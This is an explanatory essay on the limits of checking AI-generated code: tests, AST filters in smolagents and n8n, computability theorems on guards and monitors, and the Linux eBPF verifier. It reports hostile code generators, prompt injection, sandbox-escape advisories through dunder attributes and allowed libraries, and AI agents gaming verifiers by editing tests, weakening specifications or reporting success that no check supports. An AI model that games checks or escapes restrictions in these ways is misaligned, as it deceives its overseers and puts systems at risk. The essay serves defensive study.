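# What bounded checks of generated code can and cannot guarantee

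## What a check on a program can promise

Language models can write working programs from plain-language descriptions, and the people who ask for these programs often run them without reading the code. The programs are usually checked in some way: by a filter that rejects certain constructs, a set of tests, a monitor that tracks what the program does, or a tool that searches for inputs on which it fails. Most of these checks do not prove mathematically that the program is correct. They take less work than a proof and catch real defects, but each misses some kinds of defect, and passing a check does not show which kinds it missed. The theory of computation also sets a limit on checking that engineering cannot remove, though this limit is narrower than it first sounds.

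### Accident and design

Programmers rarely inspect the machine code that a compiler produces, and some developers expect that they will rarely inspect generated source code either. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the software-security company Trail of Bits, rejects the comparison because a compiler, unlike a language model, is required to preserve the meaning of the program it translates. The essay describes a test in which three models were asked to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer. All three returned the obvious one-line function, which is not quite equivalent to the original. C integers have a fixed width, and C leaves the behavior undefined when the sum no longer fits, whereas Python integers grow to hold it.

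Slips of this kind matter most where someone can exploit them. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task describes what the code must do and never mentions security. Hidden tests grade function and security separately, and the security tests replay an attack against the running program. Six frontier coding agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack on 25.1%. Every task targets a place where an earlier version of the software was vulnerable, and Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured hard cases, so the figures do not estimate how often everyday generated code is insecure. They do show that functional tests reveal little about security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports a similar gap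 on another benchmark, BaxBench, where exploits succeeded against around half of the generated backend applications that worked correctly.

An *untrusted generator* is any source of programs, such as a language model, whose output may be wrong by accident or by design. The two cases call for different assumptions. Suppose the errors are accidental, and a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random from ordinary use. A program that fails on 0.3% of such inputs would pass all 1,000 tests only about one time in twenty, so a clean run is decent evidence that failures in ordinary use are rarer than 0.3%. This reasoning works because an accidental bug is unrelated to the tester's choice of inputs.

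*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) names three ways a code generator can become hostile: a compromised provider, poisoned training data, and prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it was given as material. The paper assumes that the generator may hide a harmful effect behind a branch that no test exercises. For such a program, 1,000 clean runs are no evidence about what happens when an attacker triggers that branch. This is a position paper without measurements, so it doesn't establish how common the threat is.

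Some behaviour falls between accident and sabotage. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a verification system in which AI agents write all the code and all the proofs. Philipp assumes that the agents, though not malicious in any targeted sense, may game whatever earns them a passing verdict. They may weaken a specification until it is trivial, edit the tests, or report a success that no check supports. He cites a research pipeline in which a model learned to get past the verifier by inserting a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. A design that withstands such gaming has to treat the agent much as it would treat an adversary.

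Random testing is not safe to rely on even when the code generator is honest, because an attacker may supply the inputs. Livshits (2026) points out in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that the flaws attackers pay for tend to be on rare paths, such as error handling and unusual parser cases. When an automated search of a large program finds no flaws, that is often because it did not reach the code where they would be, and an attacker with a better model or more patience can search elsewhere.

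### One function, four defects

A small example makes it easier to compare checks. The request reads: "Add up this list of amounts, limiting each one to the cap." The amounts are whole numbers of cents, and refunds appear as negative amounts. The cap is any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, the range that fits in 32 bits. The person asking wants no single entry, payment or refund, to move the total by more than the cap. A correct version in Python is short:

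```python
def total(amounts, cap):
    result = 0
    for a in amounts:
        result += max(-cap, min(a, cap))
    return result
```

With a cap of 500, the amounts 50, 700 and −900 give 50 + 500 − 500 = 50. Four defective versions of the function differ from it as follows:

- The *file-writing* variant returns the right total and also writes the amounts to a file.
- The *single-value* variant is right for every cap except one, say 1,618,033,988, for which its total is one cent too high.
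- The *long-list* variant ignores everything after the 64th amount.
- The *misread* variant limits payments and leaves refunds alone, so the three amounts above give 50 + 500 − 900 = −350.

An author's motives cannot be inferred from a program's text alone, though the file-writing and single-value variants look like sabotage and the other two like carelessness. The single-value variant is the hardest to catch with random testing. A million tests with caps drawn evenly from the whole range would have about a 0.02% chance of hitting the bad value. The misread variant comes from an ambiguous request, which never mentioned refunds. Trail of Bits observes that a model given an ambiguous request writes code for whichever interpretation it arrives at. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) loosely supports including the long-list and misread variants, since it lists incomplete functions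 and results that do not match the prompt among the kinds of bug that researchers have reported.

### The three parts of a guarantee

A *guarantee* is a statement that a named property holds on a named set of executions, provided that named assumptions hold. An execution is one run of the program on one input. "It passed the checks" is no guarantee in this sense, since it names neither the property nor the runs nor the assumptions. Four common checks fill in the parts very differently:

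| Check | Property | Executions covered | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A syntax rule: no `import`, no call to `open` | The text contains neither construct | All, since the text is the same on every run | The checker and the interpreter parse the text alike. To conclude "writes no file", also: no other construct reaches the file system |
| *n* tests | The output equals the expected output | The *n* runs that took place | The expected outputs are right. To conclude anything about later runs, also: the program behaves in use as it does under test |
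| A search to bound *k* | No violation of a stated condition | Every run in which each loop goes round at most *k* times | The condition is the right one, the solver is correct, and its model of the language matches the real language |
| A full proof | The program meets its specification | Every run that the specification covers | The specification says what the requester meant, and the proof checker, compiler, runtime and hardware work |

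The syntax rule covers every execution, but only because it checks just the program's text, so any conclusion about behaviour has to come from the assumptions. Tests check behaviour directly, but they cover almost none of the possible executions. They also depend on an *oracle*, a way of deciding whether an output is right for a given input. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct in SPARK, a verifiable subset of the Ada language, warns that an agent which writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. A model that misread the request about refunds would probably write tests that expect −350.

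*Bounded model checking*, the search to bound *k*, uses a solver to check all the short executions at once instead of a sample of them. A full proof removes the bound and covers the most executions of the four, but it still depends on assumptions. The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For a proof, it includes the *specification*, the precise statement of what the program must do. The SPARK project's proofs are about source code, but the machine runs the output of an unverified compiler. Hu and colleagues stress that when one of a proof's assumptions fails, nothing in the running program shows that the proof no longer applies.

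Philipp gives an example of a fully stated guarantee. When his system certifies a result, it guarantees that the property holds for the input as a trusted parser reads it, relative to a specification that nobody may change after review, and assuming only the items on a published list. When the system reports "not certified", the property may or may not hold. Few checks on generated code come with a statement this exact, so part of judging them is writing that statement.

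### Soundness, misses and false alarms

A *sound* check never accepts a program that violates its property. A check can make two kinds of error. It can accept a defective program, which is a *miss*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false alarm*. A text filter that looks for the letters "open" would raise a false alarm on a correct version of the example function if it contained a variable called `opening_balance`.

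A check is sound only relative to the property it checks. For example, a check that is sound for "writes no file" will accept the single-value variant, which writes no file. This is a miss because the user's program is defective, but the check is still sound. Sound checks can therefore miss many defects, and a vendor who advertises soundness without naming the property gives users very little information.

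Writers use "sound" and "complete" differently. In the coding-standards wiki of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a tool is "sound" if it raises no false alarms and "complete" if it finds every violation, which is close to the reverse of the usage here. Yannis Smaragdakis, of the University of Athens, reconciles the two usages by calling an analysis sound if whatever it reports is true. A type checker reports that a program is free of type errors, so it is sound if it misses none. A bug finder reports that a particular bug is real, so it is sound if it raises no false alarms.

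False alarms are, in one sense, less serious than missed violations. Philipp notes that when a verified checker rejects a valid proof, the system loses coverage but never soundness. Bertrand Meyer, in a column for Communications of the ACM, accepts that false alarms cause no catastrophes in principle but finds them almost as bad as missed violations in practice. The reason, according to the SEI wiki, is that too many false alarms teach users to ignore the tool, and they may then miss a serious violation.

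### What no guard can decide

A *guard* is a check that inspects a program before it runs. An ideal guard would be *exact*, meaning sound and free of false alarms. Whether an exact guard can exist depends on what it has to detect.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, establishes that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Behaviour here means what the program does, such as writing a file. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word `open`, which a simple scan can check.

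Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. A perfect detector of file-writing programs would make this possible, so no such detector can exist. For any program M, we could build a new program that runs M without touching any file and then, if M finishes, writes one. The new program writes a file exactly when M finishes, so the detector would reveal whether M finishes. Running a program on a given input will eventually expose any file write it makes, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that never writes a file, that it never will.

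Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, applied this to security checks. A policy separates acceptable programs from forbidden ones, and it is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes and sorts every program correctly. They show, directly from the definitions, that checks made before a program runs can exactly enforce the decidable policies and no others. "The program halts within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so a checker can simulate it on every possible input of that length. "The program eventually halts" is undecidable. A checker can still enforce it safely by accepting only programs that halt within 100 steps, but it will reject good programs that need 101. The three authors count simulating the program as a check made beforehand, provided that the check always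 ends with a yes or a no, so the theorem also covers tests with a time limit and searches to a bound.

Twenty years later Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, restated the result for the output of language models and added a second half. They assume a model that can emit every finite string, given the right prompt and the right random choices. Then:

1. An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.
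2. If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs, and every sound guard rejects infinitely many permitted ones.

The paper is a November 2026 preprint, marked version 0.1, but the proof is short enough to check by hand. If an algorithm decides the policy, that algorithm can serve as the guard. For the converse, suppose an exact guard exists. The guard takes a prompt as well as an output, so to decide whether a string *w* is forbidden, an algorithm can try prompts and random choices in order until the model emits *w*, then run the guard on that prompt and *w*. The search must end because the model can emit every string, so the policy is decidable.

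A sound guard for an undecidable policy must reject infinitely many permitted programs. If a guard erred on only finitely many programs, a programmer could list them in a table with the correct verdicts, consult the table first, and use the guard for everything else. This combination would decide the policy, which is impossible. The guard must therefore err on infinitely many programs. Because a sound guard never accepts a forbidden program, all of those errors are rejections of permitted programs.

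A cleverer guard has the same limit, even if it is itself a language model. Adding randomness does not remove the limit either. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, every randomised guard errs with probability at least one half on some output.

### What the theorem leaves open

False alarms can still be rare under this theorem, because it counts strings, and an infinite set of strings can be arbitrarily rare in practice. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set contains nearly all the probability, say more than 99.9%. A guard that accepts the permitted members of that set and rejects everything else is sound, and fewer than 0.1% of outputs are false alarms. This proves that such a guard exists, but no single algorithm can build one for every finite set. Still, it means that the theorem implies no minimum error rate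 for any particular tool, and only measurement can supply one.

A low average error offers little protection against an adversary. Let α be the probability that an adversary is behind a given use of the generator, σ the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden program past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that such a program causes. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, whatever the average error on ordinary outputs. If one use in a thousand is hostile, the adversary succeeds half the time, and the smallest loss is $1 million, the expected loss is at least $500 per use. A sound guard makes σ zero, so soundness is much more valuable against sabotage than against carelessness.

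The theorem assumes that a model can emit every string, but real models stop at some length. There are finitely many programs up to a fixed length, so an exact guard for them exists in principle, such as a table of verdicts. But no algorithm can produce the right guard from the length limit alone. Such an algorithm would decide the original policy, because we could check any program by building the guard for its length. So the theorem does not rule out an exact guard for a particular length-limited model, but it doesn't help us find one.

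Restricting the language is more practical. If every program that the generator may submit halts within a number of steps that the checker can compute from the program's text, the checker can determine what the program does on a given input by running it. To have this effect, the restriction must limit what programs can compute, not just their format. It is also still possible to prove a particular program correct, because the theorem excludes only a procedure that gets every program right. People have done this for programs as large as an operating-system kernel.

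A *monitor* observes each action of a running program and can stop it, so it can enforce some policies that no check made in advance can. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that a program must never write to the boot sector of a disk. No guard can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will do so, but a monitor only has to wait until the write is about to happen. Amer and colleagues state a matching theorem that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. Such an algorithm is trivial when the policy is a list of forbidden actions, and the monitor is then exact as long as it sees every action and can stop each one. A monitor that treats any file write as a violation would stop the file-writing variant when it tried to write and would never interrupt a correct version.

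The same limit applies to a monitor when the harm lies in what a program writes rather than in the act of writing. Suppose the policy allows files in general but forbids delivering one that contains a harmful program. Before delivery, the monitor has to determine whether the program in the file is harmful, which is the same undecidable problem that the guard could not solve.

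## Restricted Python in smolagents and n8n

Most short programs need only a small part of their language. A function that adds up a list does not need to open a network connection or start another program, so a guard can reject any program that contains the means to do either. An *AST restriction* is a guard that checks a program's *abstract syntax tree* (AST), the tree of statements and expressions that a parser builds from source text, and rejects the program if it contains certain node types, names or imports.

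The AI company Hugging Face makes smolagents, a library for building agents that act by writing Python code. The workflow automation platform n8n lets users add their own steps in Python. Both products run this code under restrictions, and people have bypassed the restrictions in each more than once.

### How the check works

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, describe a rule set short enough to go through in full. DrugClaw is a system that answers questions about medicines by querying databases of drug information. For each query, a language model writes a short Python program that calls the database. DrugClaw then takes the program through five steps:

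1. *Parse.* The parser turns the text into a tree. For the example function `total`, the tree has a function definition at the top, and under it an assignment, a `for` loop and a return statement. Comments don't appear in the tree, so the word "import" in a comment cannot trigger a rule, as it could with a text pattern.
2. *Walk the tree.* The checker visits every node and rejects the program if it finds any of nine kinds: `while` loops, `with` blocks, three asynchronous constructs, class definitions, the small unnamed functions called lambdas, and `global` and `nonlocal` declarations.
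3. *Check the imports.* The program may import only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`, which handle data formats, arithmetic, text matching and averages.
4. *Reduce the built-ins.* Python normally gives every program a set of functions that need no import, including `open`, which opens files, and `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code. DrugClaw supplies only 24 built-in names, such as `len`, `max`, `min` and `print`.
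5. *Run behind a proxy, with a time limit.* The program reaches the database through a proxy, an object that passes on ordinary requests and refuses access to certain internals.

If the program fails at any step, DrugClaw runs a standard query instead. The correct version of `total` would pass because it contains none of the nine constructs, imports nothing, and calls only `max` and `min`.

Wang and colleagues report that, in ordinary use, the validation rejected fewer than 1% of generated programs and the time limit stopped fewer than 0.5% of database calls. The rules therefore rarely interfered with legitimate work on this task. These figures come from a model answering questions about drugs, so they don't measure how well the rules would stop an attacker.

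Like any syntax rule, steps 2 and 3 guarantee only that the program's text contains none of the nine constructs and imports nothing beyond the four modules. They do not guarantee even that the program stops; the time limit in step 5 does that. Wang and colleagues say they chose the banned nodes partly to exclude unbounded iteration, but the ban does not cover plain function definitions, and a function can call itself. A function that calls itself twice at each level, to a depth of 100, would make more than 10³⁰ calls. A `for` loop can also run indefinitely if its body keeps adding to the list it runs over.

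### Deny lists and allow lists

A rule can list what it forbids (a *deny list*) or what it permits (an *allow list*). If whoever writes the list forgets an item, a checker with a deny list accepts it, which may be a miss, while one with an allow list rejects it, which may be a false alarm but does no damage. DrugClaw has a deny list for tree nodes and allow lists for imports and built-ins.

By default, n8n also combines an allow list with a deny list. According to its *task runners* settings page, Python steps can't import any modules until an administrator adds them to an allow list. Built-ins are restricted by a deny list of 18 names, including `open`, `eval`, `getattr` and `type`. If a future version of Python added a dangerous built-in function, n8n would allow it until someone added it to the deny list, while DrugClaw's rules would block it until someone approved it.

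The smolagents design uses allow lists most extensively. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial for version 1.13.0 of the library, describes the company's custom interpreter. It loads the program's syntax tree and runs the operations one by one, instead of passing the program to ordinary Python. Any operation the developers have not defined raises an error. Programs can import only modules on an authorised list, and the interpreter stops an infinite `while` loop with an error after a million iterations.

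An allow list protects well against anything its author did not think of, but not against a permitted item that can do more than the author realised. Python has many such items.

### Why syntax does not settle behaviour

Some languages, such as the one used for eBPF programs in the Linux kernel, are deliberately simple enough for a checker to work out in advance what a program may do. Python, however, is designed to let a running program inspect and change almost anything. Three consequences of this design make restricted Python hard to get right.

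The first is that a program can reach things indirectly. Every value in Python, even a number, has internal attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores ("dunder" attributes). They lead from the value to its type, and from there to other parts of the running interpreter. A program may be able to follow these links to a forbidden function without ever naming it. It may also assemble an attribute's name from pieces of text while it runs, so the name never appears in the tree. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could in principle get from the database object back into the host program, even within the restricted language, which is why DrugClaw has a proxy that refuses access to dunder attributes. However, a proxy protects only the object it wraps, and every other value in the program has dunder attributes too.

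Permitted libraries are another source of trouble, because permission to use a library is permission to use everything the library can do. Hugging Face warns that even `random`, Python's module for random numbers, holds a reference to the module that runs operating-system commands. The smolagents interpreter blocks that particular route. It can't block a library from doing its proper job, though. The tutorial's example is Pillow, a library for processing images, which has to be able to save them. A program with permission to use Pillow could save 10,000 images and fill up the disk, and the interpreter would raise no error. (The code in the tutorial contains a slip, so that it saves to the same file 10,000 times. The interpreter would not catch that either.)

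Finally, the language itself changes. RestrictedPython, an open-source package for web applications that let their users write scripts, defines a subset of Python that its developers consider safe. Python 3.11 introduced `except*`, a new form of error handling, and RestrictedPython accepted it from version 6.0. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025), a security notice from January 2025, reports that a bug in how Python handled `except*` caused the interpreter to treat one type of value as another. A program could use the bug to get around RestrictedPython's restrictions. Version 8.0 of RestrictedPython prevented this by no longer accepting `except*`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025), the developers think the bug should be fixed in Python itself.

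This case complicates the simple advice to prefer allow lists. An allow list should have kept the new feature out, while a deny list would have let it in automatically. But users want new features, which puts pressure on developers to add them to the allow list, and nobody could have seen the bug from the syntax of `except*`. Every restriction of this kind relies on the interpreter being correct.

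### What the advisories record

Public databases list reported security flaws under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, and two such entries concern smolagents. The first, *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how attackers could use libraries and functions on the allow list to run any code on the host computer, even though the interpreter made checks before and during the run. Five weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) attributed a second escape to incomplete checks on dunder attributes. An attacker can exploit this flaw only through prompt injection, which leads the model to write the harmful program.

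The record for n8n is longer, with at least six entries for its Python step in the first half of 2026:

- NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail* attributes an escape to string formatting and exception handling, two everyday features of the language.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) classes the next one only as a failure of the protection mechanism, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* blames insufficient restrictions on certain built-in objects. A deny list is prone to exactly this kind of gap, though the entry does not specify which rule was at fault.
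- OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026), the latter from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describe two more escapes without giving the mechanism.
- GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) describes a way past the AST check itself. It was less serious than the others. On some configurations it exposed settings of the process that runs the code, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56777* (2026) gives it a severity of 5.3.

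The table lists the dates and the versions that closed each gap. The versions for CVE-2026-0863 follow from the affected ranges in the GCVE database and in AhnLab's *N8n Security Update Advisory*.

| Flaw | Product | Published | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | smolagents | 27 July 2025 | 1.17.0 |
| CVE-2025-9959 | smolagents | 3 September 2025 | 1.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-0863 | n8n | 18 January 2026 | 1.123.14, 2.3.5, 2.4.2 |
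| CVE-2026-25115 | n8n | 4 February 2026 | 2.4.8 |
| CVE-2026-27494 | n8n | 25 February 2026 | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-42234 | n8n | 4 May 2026 | 1.123.32, 2.17.4, 2.18.1 |
| CVE-2026-56777 | n8n | 16 June 2026 | 2.25.7, 2.26.2 |
| CVE-2026-49444 | n8n | 23 June 2026 | 1.123.48, 2.21.8, 2.22.4 |

In both products, a version that closed one gap still contained another. Smolagents 1.17.0 closed the first gap in the table but not the second, and n8n 2.4.8 was still open to a flaw that became public three weeks after the one it fixed. Each repair blocked only one of the many ways Python code can get around the restrictions.

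The list shows what attackers could have done, not how often anyone did it, and its length depends partly on how hard researchers looked. Exploiting the n8n flaws also required an account on the system, in most cases one with permission to create or edit workflows. This requirement offers little protection when the code comes from an untrusted generator, because a user with such an account may paste in a model's program without reading it.

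### What a separate container changed

The damage from the same escape depended heavily on where n8n ran the code. The Python steps run in a component called a task runner, which administrators can run in two modes. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner on its own machine and under its own user identity. In external mode, the runner has its own *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, next to the main program.

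In internal mode, CVE-2026-0863 could let an attacker take over the whole n8n installation. In external mode, the attacker's code ran inside the runner's container and did not reach the main program, so NVD considers the flaw much less serious there. GitLab likewise recommends a severity below 9.9 for CVE-2026-25115 in external mode.

n8n's *Set up task runners* is frank about the difference. The company calls internal mode "insecure by design" and warns that code which escapes from the runner can then do whatever n8n can, such as reading stored passwords and keys. It advises against internal mode in production and plans to remove it. Yet internal mode was the default when these flaws became public, so administrators who had never chosen a mode had the more dangerous one.

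The container didn't change which programs got past the filter, but it added a second guarantee that doesn't depend on the filter. If the container software works, a program can affect only what is in the container, whatever it does. An attacker in the container might still interfere with other users' tasks on the same runner, as NVD notes for CVE-2026-27494. The container may also hold secrets, and n8n's *harden task runners* recommends additional operating-system rules to stop code in the container from reading them.

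### What the makers claim

The developers of these filters promise less than the word "sandbox", used in most of the advisories, suggests. The smolagents tutorial calls the interpreter "a first layer of security" that is "certainly not watertight". It adds that the only secure way to run a model's code is to isolate it from the user's own machine. The tutorial covers version 1.13.0 and the first advisory concerns 1.14.0, so Hugging Face did not add these warnings in response to the advisory. A later reference page, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, states outright that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox". The NVD entry nevertheless treats it as the core security boundary between untrusted code and the host. Some users presumably did too, and Hugging Face fixed the flaws as security flaws.

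The attack in the second advisory uses prompt injection and doesn't need a compromised model. The tutorial's claim that a targeted attack on the interpreter requires a compromised model, which it considers unlikely with well-known models from trusted providers, therefore no longer holds. The same page lists prompt injection as a separate danger.

The developers of RestrictedPython also describe it as a tool for building a sandbox or secured environment, not as one itself. The package replaces Python's compiler with one that checks the source code, but RestrictedPython's *Basic usage* points out that the checked program still runs with access to all the usual libraries. An application that used only the compiler step would have little more than a syntax check. Developers who use the package also have to supply a reduced set of built-ins and write rules for imports and attribute access.

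The makers do claim that the filters help against accidents, and this is plausible. A model that writes a file by mistake will almost certainly call `open` or import an ordinary file module, rather than reach the file system through the internal attributes of a number. The rules cover such obvious routes well. Hugging Face reports that models have occasionally tried to run dangerous commands while attempting to be helpful, and that it has used its interpreter in a variety of projects without seeing any damage. This is a vendor's informal report about its own product, but it is consistent with the filters helping against accidents.

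### Twenty-nine checks on steel-mill controllers

An AST check can also look for careless programming unrelated to security. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python programs to control the rolling of hot steel. A slab passes through the mill several times, and before each pass the program chooses how much thickness to take off, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The researchers audited 174 such programs, and the first layer of the audit was 29 checks on the syntax tree.

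Only six of the 29 checks concern security, with rules against imports, file access and dunder attributes much like those above. The others test for mistakes that matter in a controller, such as ignoring which settings the mill currently allows, producing outputs that are out of range, dividing by a number that could be zero, or leaving a path through the code that returns no answer.

These checks found that 45% of the programs had at least one division without a safeguard. They also found one program that kept a running record in a global variable, so its answer could depend on earlier calls as well as the current state of the slab. Others stored such records on the function itself.

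The checks also raised false alarms. In the search that produced the best program, after a few attempts the model began defining small helper functions inside the controller. This is normal practice, but the check for permitted names wrongly flagged them. The best program passed 27 of the 29 checks. One of its two warnings was this false alarm, and the other was for lacking an explicit fallback when the mill does not allow the chosen setting.

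The audit reported no error-level findings for any of the 174 programs, either in these checks or in its other layers. The number of warnings was a poor guide to quality. Programs that performed better in simulation had slightly more warnings because they were longer and so had more code that could trigger one.

The best program also had a serious defect that none of the checks found. It failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the conditions of the search. One of these jobs was to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm. The slab reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove, and the mill allowed at most 3.4 mm in one pass. Because of the tiny excess, the program skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores requests below 1 mm, so the slab didn't change, and the program repeated the request until the job ran out of passes.

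No rule about kinds of syntax tree node would have caught the problem, because the code consists of ordinary comparisons and arithmetic. Siboni and colleagues give a condition that would have revealed it: if at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass, the program must request at least 1 mm. Because this condition concerns what the program does with its inputs, a checker has to run the program or analyze its arithmetic to test it.

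### The four variants

The four defective versions of `total` get much the same results here. Under DrugClaw's rules, only the file-writing variant can be blocked, because only it needs something from outside the function. If it imports a file module such as `pathlib`, the checker rejects it at step 3. If it calls `open`, it passes the tree check but fails when it runs, because `open` is not among the 24 built-ins. A file-writing variant can pass if the allow list includes a library that can write files. For example, one that saved the amounts as an image through Pillow would pass in a smolagents installation that permits Pillow. A variant that used an indirect route of the kind in the advisories would also pass.

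The other three variants pass under any reasonable rule set. Each differs from the correct version by a line or less:

- The single-value variant adds `if cap == 1618033988: result += 1`.
- The long-list variant loops over `amounts[:64]` instead of `amounts`.
- The misread variant has `min(a, cap)` where the correct version has `max(-cap, min(a, cap))`.

A checker that rejected every `if` statement or every slice of a list would also reject most useful programs. A narrower rule might flag any comparison between an input and a large constant. It would catch the single-value variant as written here, but a saboteur could calculate the constant from smaller numbers, and legitimate programs also compare inputs with constants. No such rule would catch the misread variant, because it contains nothing that the correct version lacks. It is wrong only because the person who asked for the code wanted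 refunds handled differently.

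## The Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF programs

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a verifier that establishes facts about a program's behaviour before the program runs, whereas the filters on Python code establish facts only about a program's text. The verifier checks programs written for eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a system that lets users add small programs to a running kernel. eBPF grew out of a language for choosing which network packets to capture. Companies now use it to spread traffic across servers, block denial-of-service attacks, control access and monitor machines.

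When an ordinary program writes to a wrong address, the kernel can stop it while the rest of the machine keeps running. An eBPF program runs inside the kernel, where the same mistake could corrupt other programs' data or crash the machine. The kernel's developers don't control who writes these programs, so a part of the kernel called the *eBPF verifier* examines each one when a user loads it. The kernel doesn't run a program that the verifier rejects.

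### Following every path

A compiler first turns the source code, often written in C, into eBPF bytecode, which consists of instructions for a simple virtual machine with eleven 64-bit registers. The instructions do arithmetic, compare values, jump, read and write memory, and call functions. None of them opens a file or a network connection, so for anything beyond calculation and memory, a program has to call a *helper*, a function that the kernel provides. Each type of eBPF program has its own list of permitted helpers. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page notes that packet filters and tracing programs may have completely different lists, and that the verifier also checks the arguments of every call.

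The verifier works in two passes. The first checks the program's overall structure and rejects, for example, programs with unreachable instructions. Current kernels accept a loop if the verifier can follow it to its end, although the documentation still describes the first pass as ruling out loops.

The second pass starts at the first instruction and simulates the program along every path. It has no actual inputs, so it records what kind of value each register holds and which values are possible. It enforces some rules using the kinds alone. A program may not read a register it has never written. It may not use a plain number as an address, and adding two addresses gives a plain number. Many programs keep data in a *map*, a memory area they share with ordinary programs. Looking up a map entry gives "an address or null", and the program must test for null before it uses the result.

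If the verifier can't determine which way a conditional jump will go, it follows both branches. The number of paths can therefore double with each such jump. To limit the work, the verifier stops following a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state already covers. It also rejects any program that takes more than one million simulated instructions to check.

Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, measured how quickly a program can use up the verifier's instruction budget. The verifier simulated 30,013 instructions to check a program that ran a three-instruction loop 10,000 times, and it rejected the program when the loop ran 350,000 times. Branches used up the budget much faster. A program with sixteen branches in a row, each changing a running value so that no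 two paths could merge, required 393,224 simulated instructions, and one with eighteen exceeded the budget.

### Ranges and known bits

The second pass uses *abstract interpretation*, which runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. A description may be a range, such as "between 2 and 6". Each operation on values has a counterpart on descriptions, so adding 10 to this range gives "between 12 and 16".

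The method is reliable if every counterpart is sound. If γ(*a*) is the set of values that a description *a* covers, then the counterpart *g* of an operation *f* is sound when *f*(γ(*a*)) ⊆ γ(*g*(*a*)). This means that the new description covers every result *f* can produce from a value that *a* covers. When this holds at every step, no run of the program can produce a value outside the descriptions. However, the descriptions may cover values that never occur. If a register can only hold 1, 4 or 6, its range is 1 to 6, which also includes 2, 3 and 5.

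Up to version 7.1-rc1 of the kernel, the verifier kept four ranges for each register, a signed and an unsigned one for its full 64 bits and the same for its lower 32 bits. It also kept a *tristate number*, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. The tristate number 01x0, for example, covers 4 and 6. If the range is 2 to 6, the verifier can use the known bits to narrow it to 4 to 6.

Suppose a map entry holds an array of 64 amounts, each eight bytes long. The array then occupies 512 bytes, numbered 0 to 511. A program takes an index `i` from one byte of a network packet and adds the corresponding amount to a sum:

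```c
if (i >= 64)
    return 0;
sum += amounts[i];
```

One byte can hold any number from 0 to 255, so the verifier starts with this range for `i`. The read begins at byte 8 × `i` and covers eight bytes. Without the test, it could reach byte 2,047, far outside the array. With the test, the program gets to the last line only if `i` is at most 63, so the verifier lowers the maximum on that path. The last possible read then covers bytes 504 to 511, which is just inside. A programmer who wrote `>` instead of `>=` would leave room for an index of 64, and the verifier would reject the program:

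| Test before the read | Range of `i` at the read | Last byte the read can reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 255 | 2,047 | Rejected |
| `if (i > 64) return 0;` | 0 to 64 | 519 | Rejected |
| `if (i >= 64) return 0;` | 0 to 63 | 511 | Accepted |

The verifier also uses the known bits to enforce alignment rules for memory accesses. Multiplying by 8 here leaves the lowest three bits at 0, so every read starts a multiple of eight bytes into the array.

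The same reasoning works when the size of the data is unknown at load time. In an example from the documentation, a program computes the address 14 bytes after the start of a packet and compares it with the packet's end. On the path where the packet is long enough, the verifier marks the first 14 bytes as safe to read, so the program can read bytes 12 and 13.

### What acceptance guarantees

A program that the verifier accepts is guaranteed to access only memory that it is allowed to access and to finish after a limited number of instructions, every time it runs. This guarantee holds if the verifier is correct, the kernel's compiler translates the bytecode faithfully into machine code, and the helpers, the rest of the kernel and the hardware work.

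This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the verifier also rejects some good programs.

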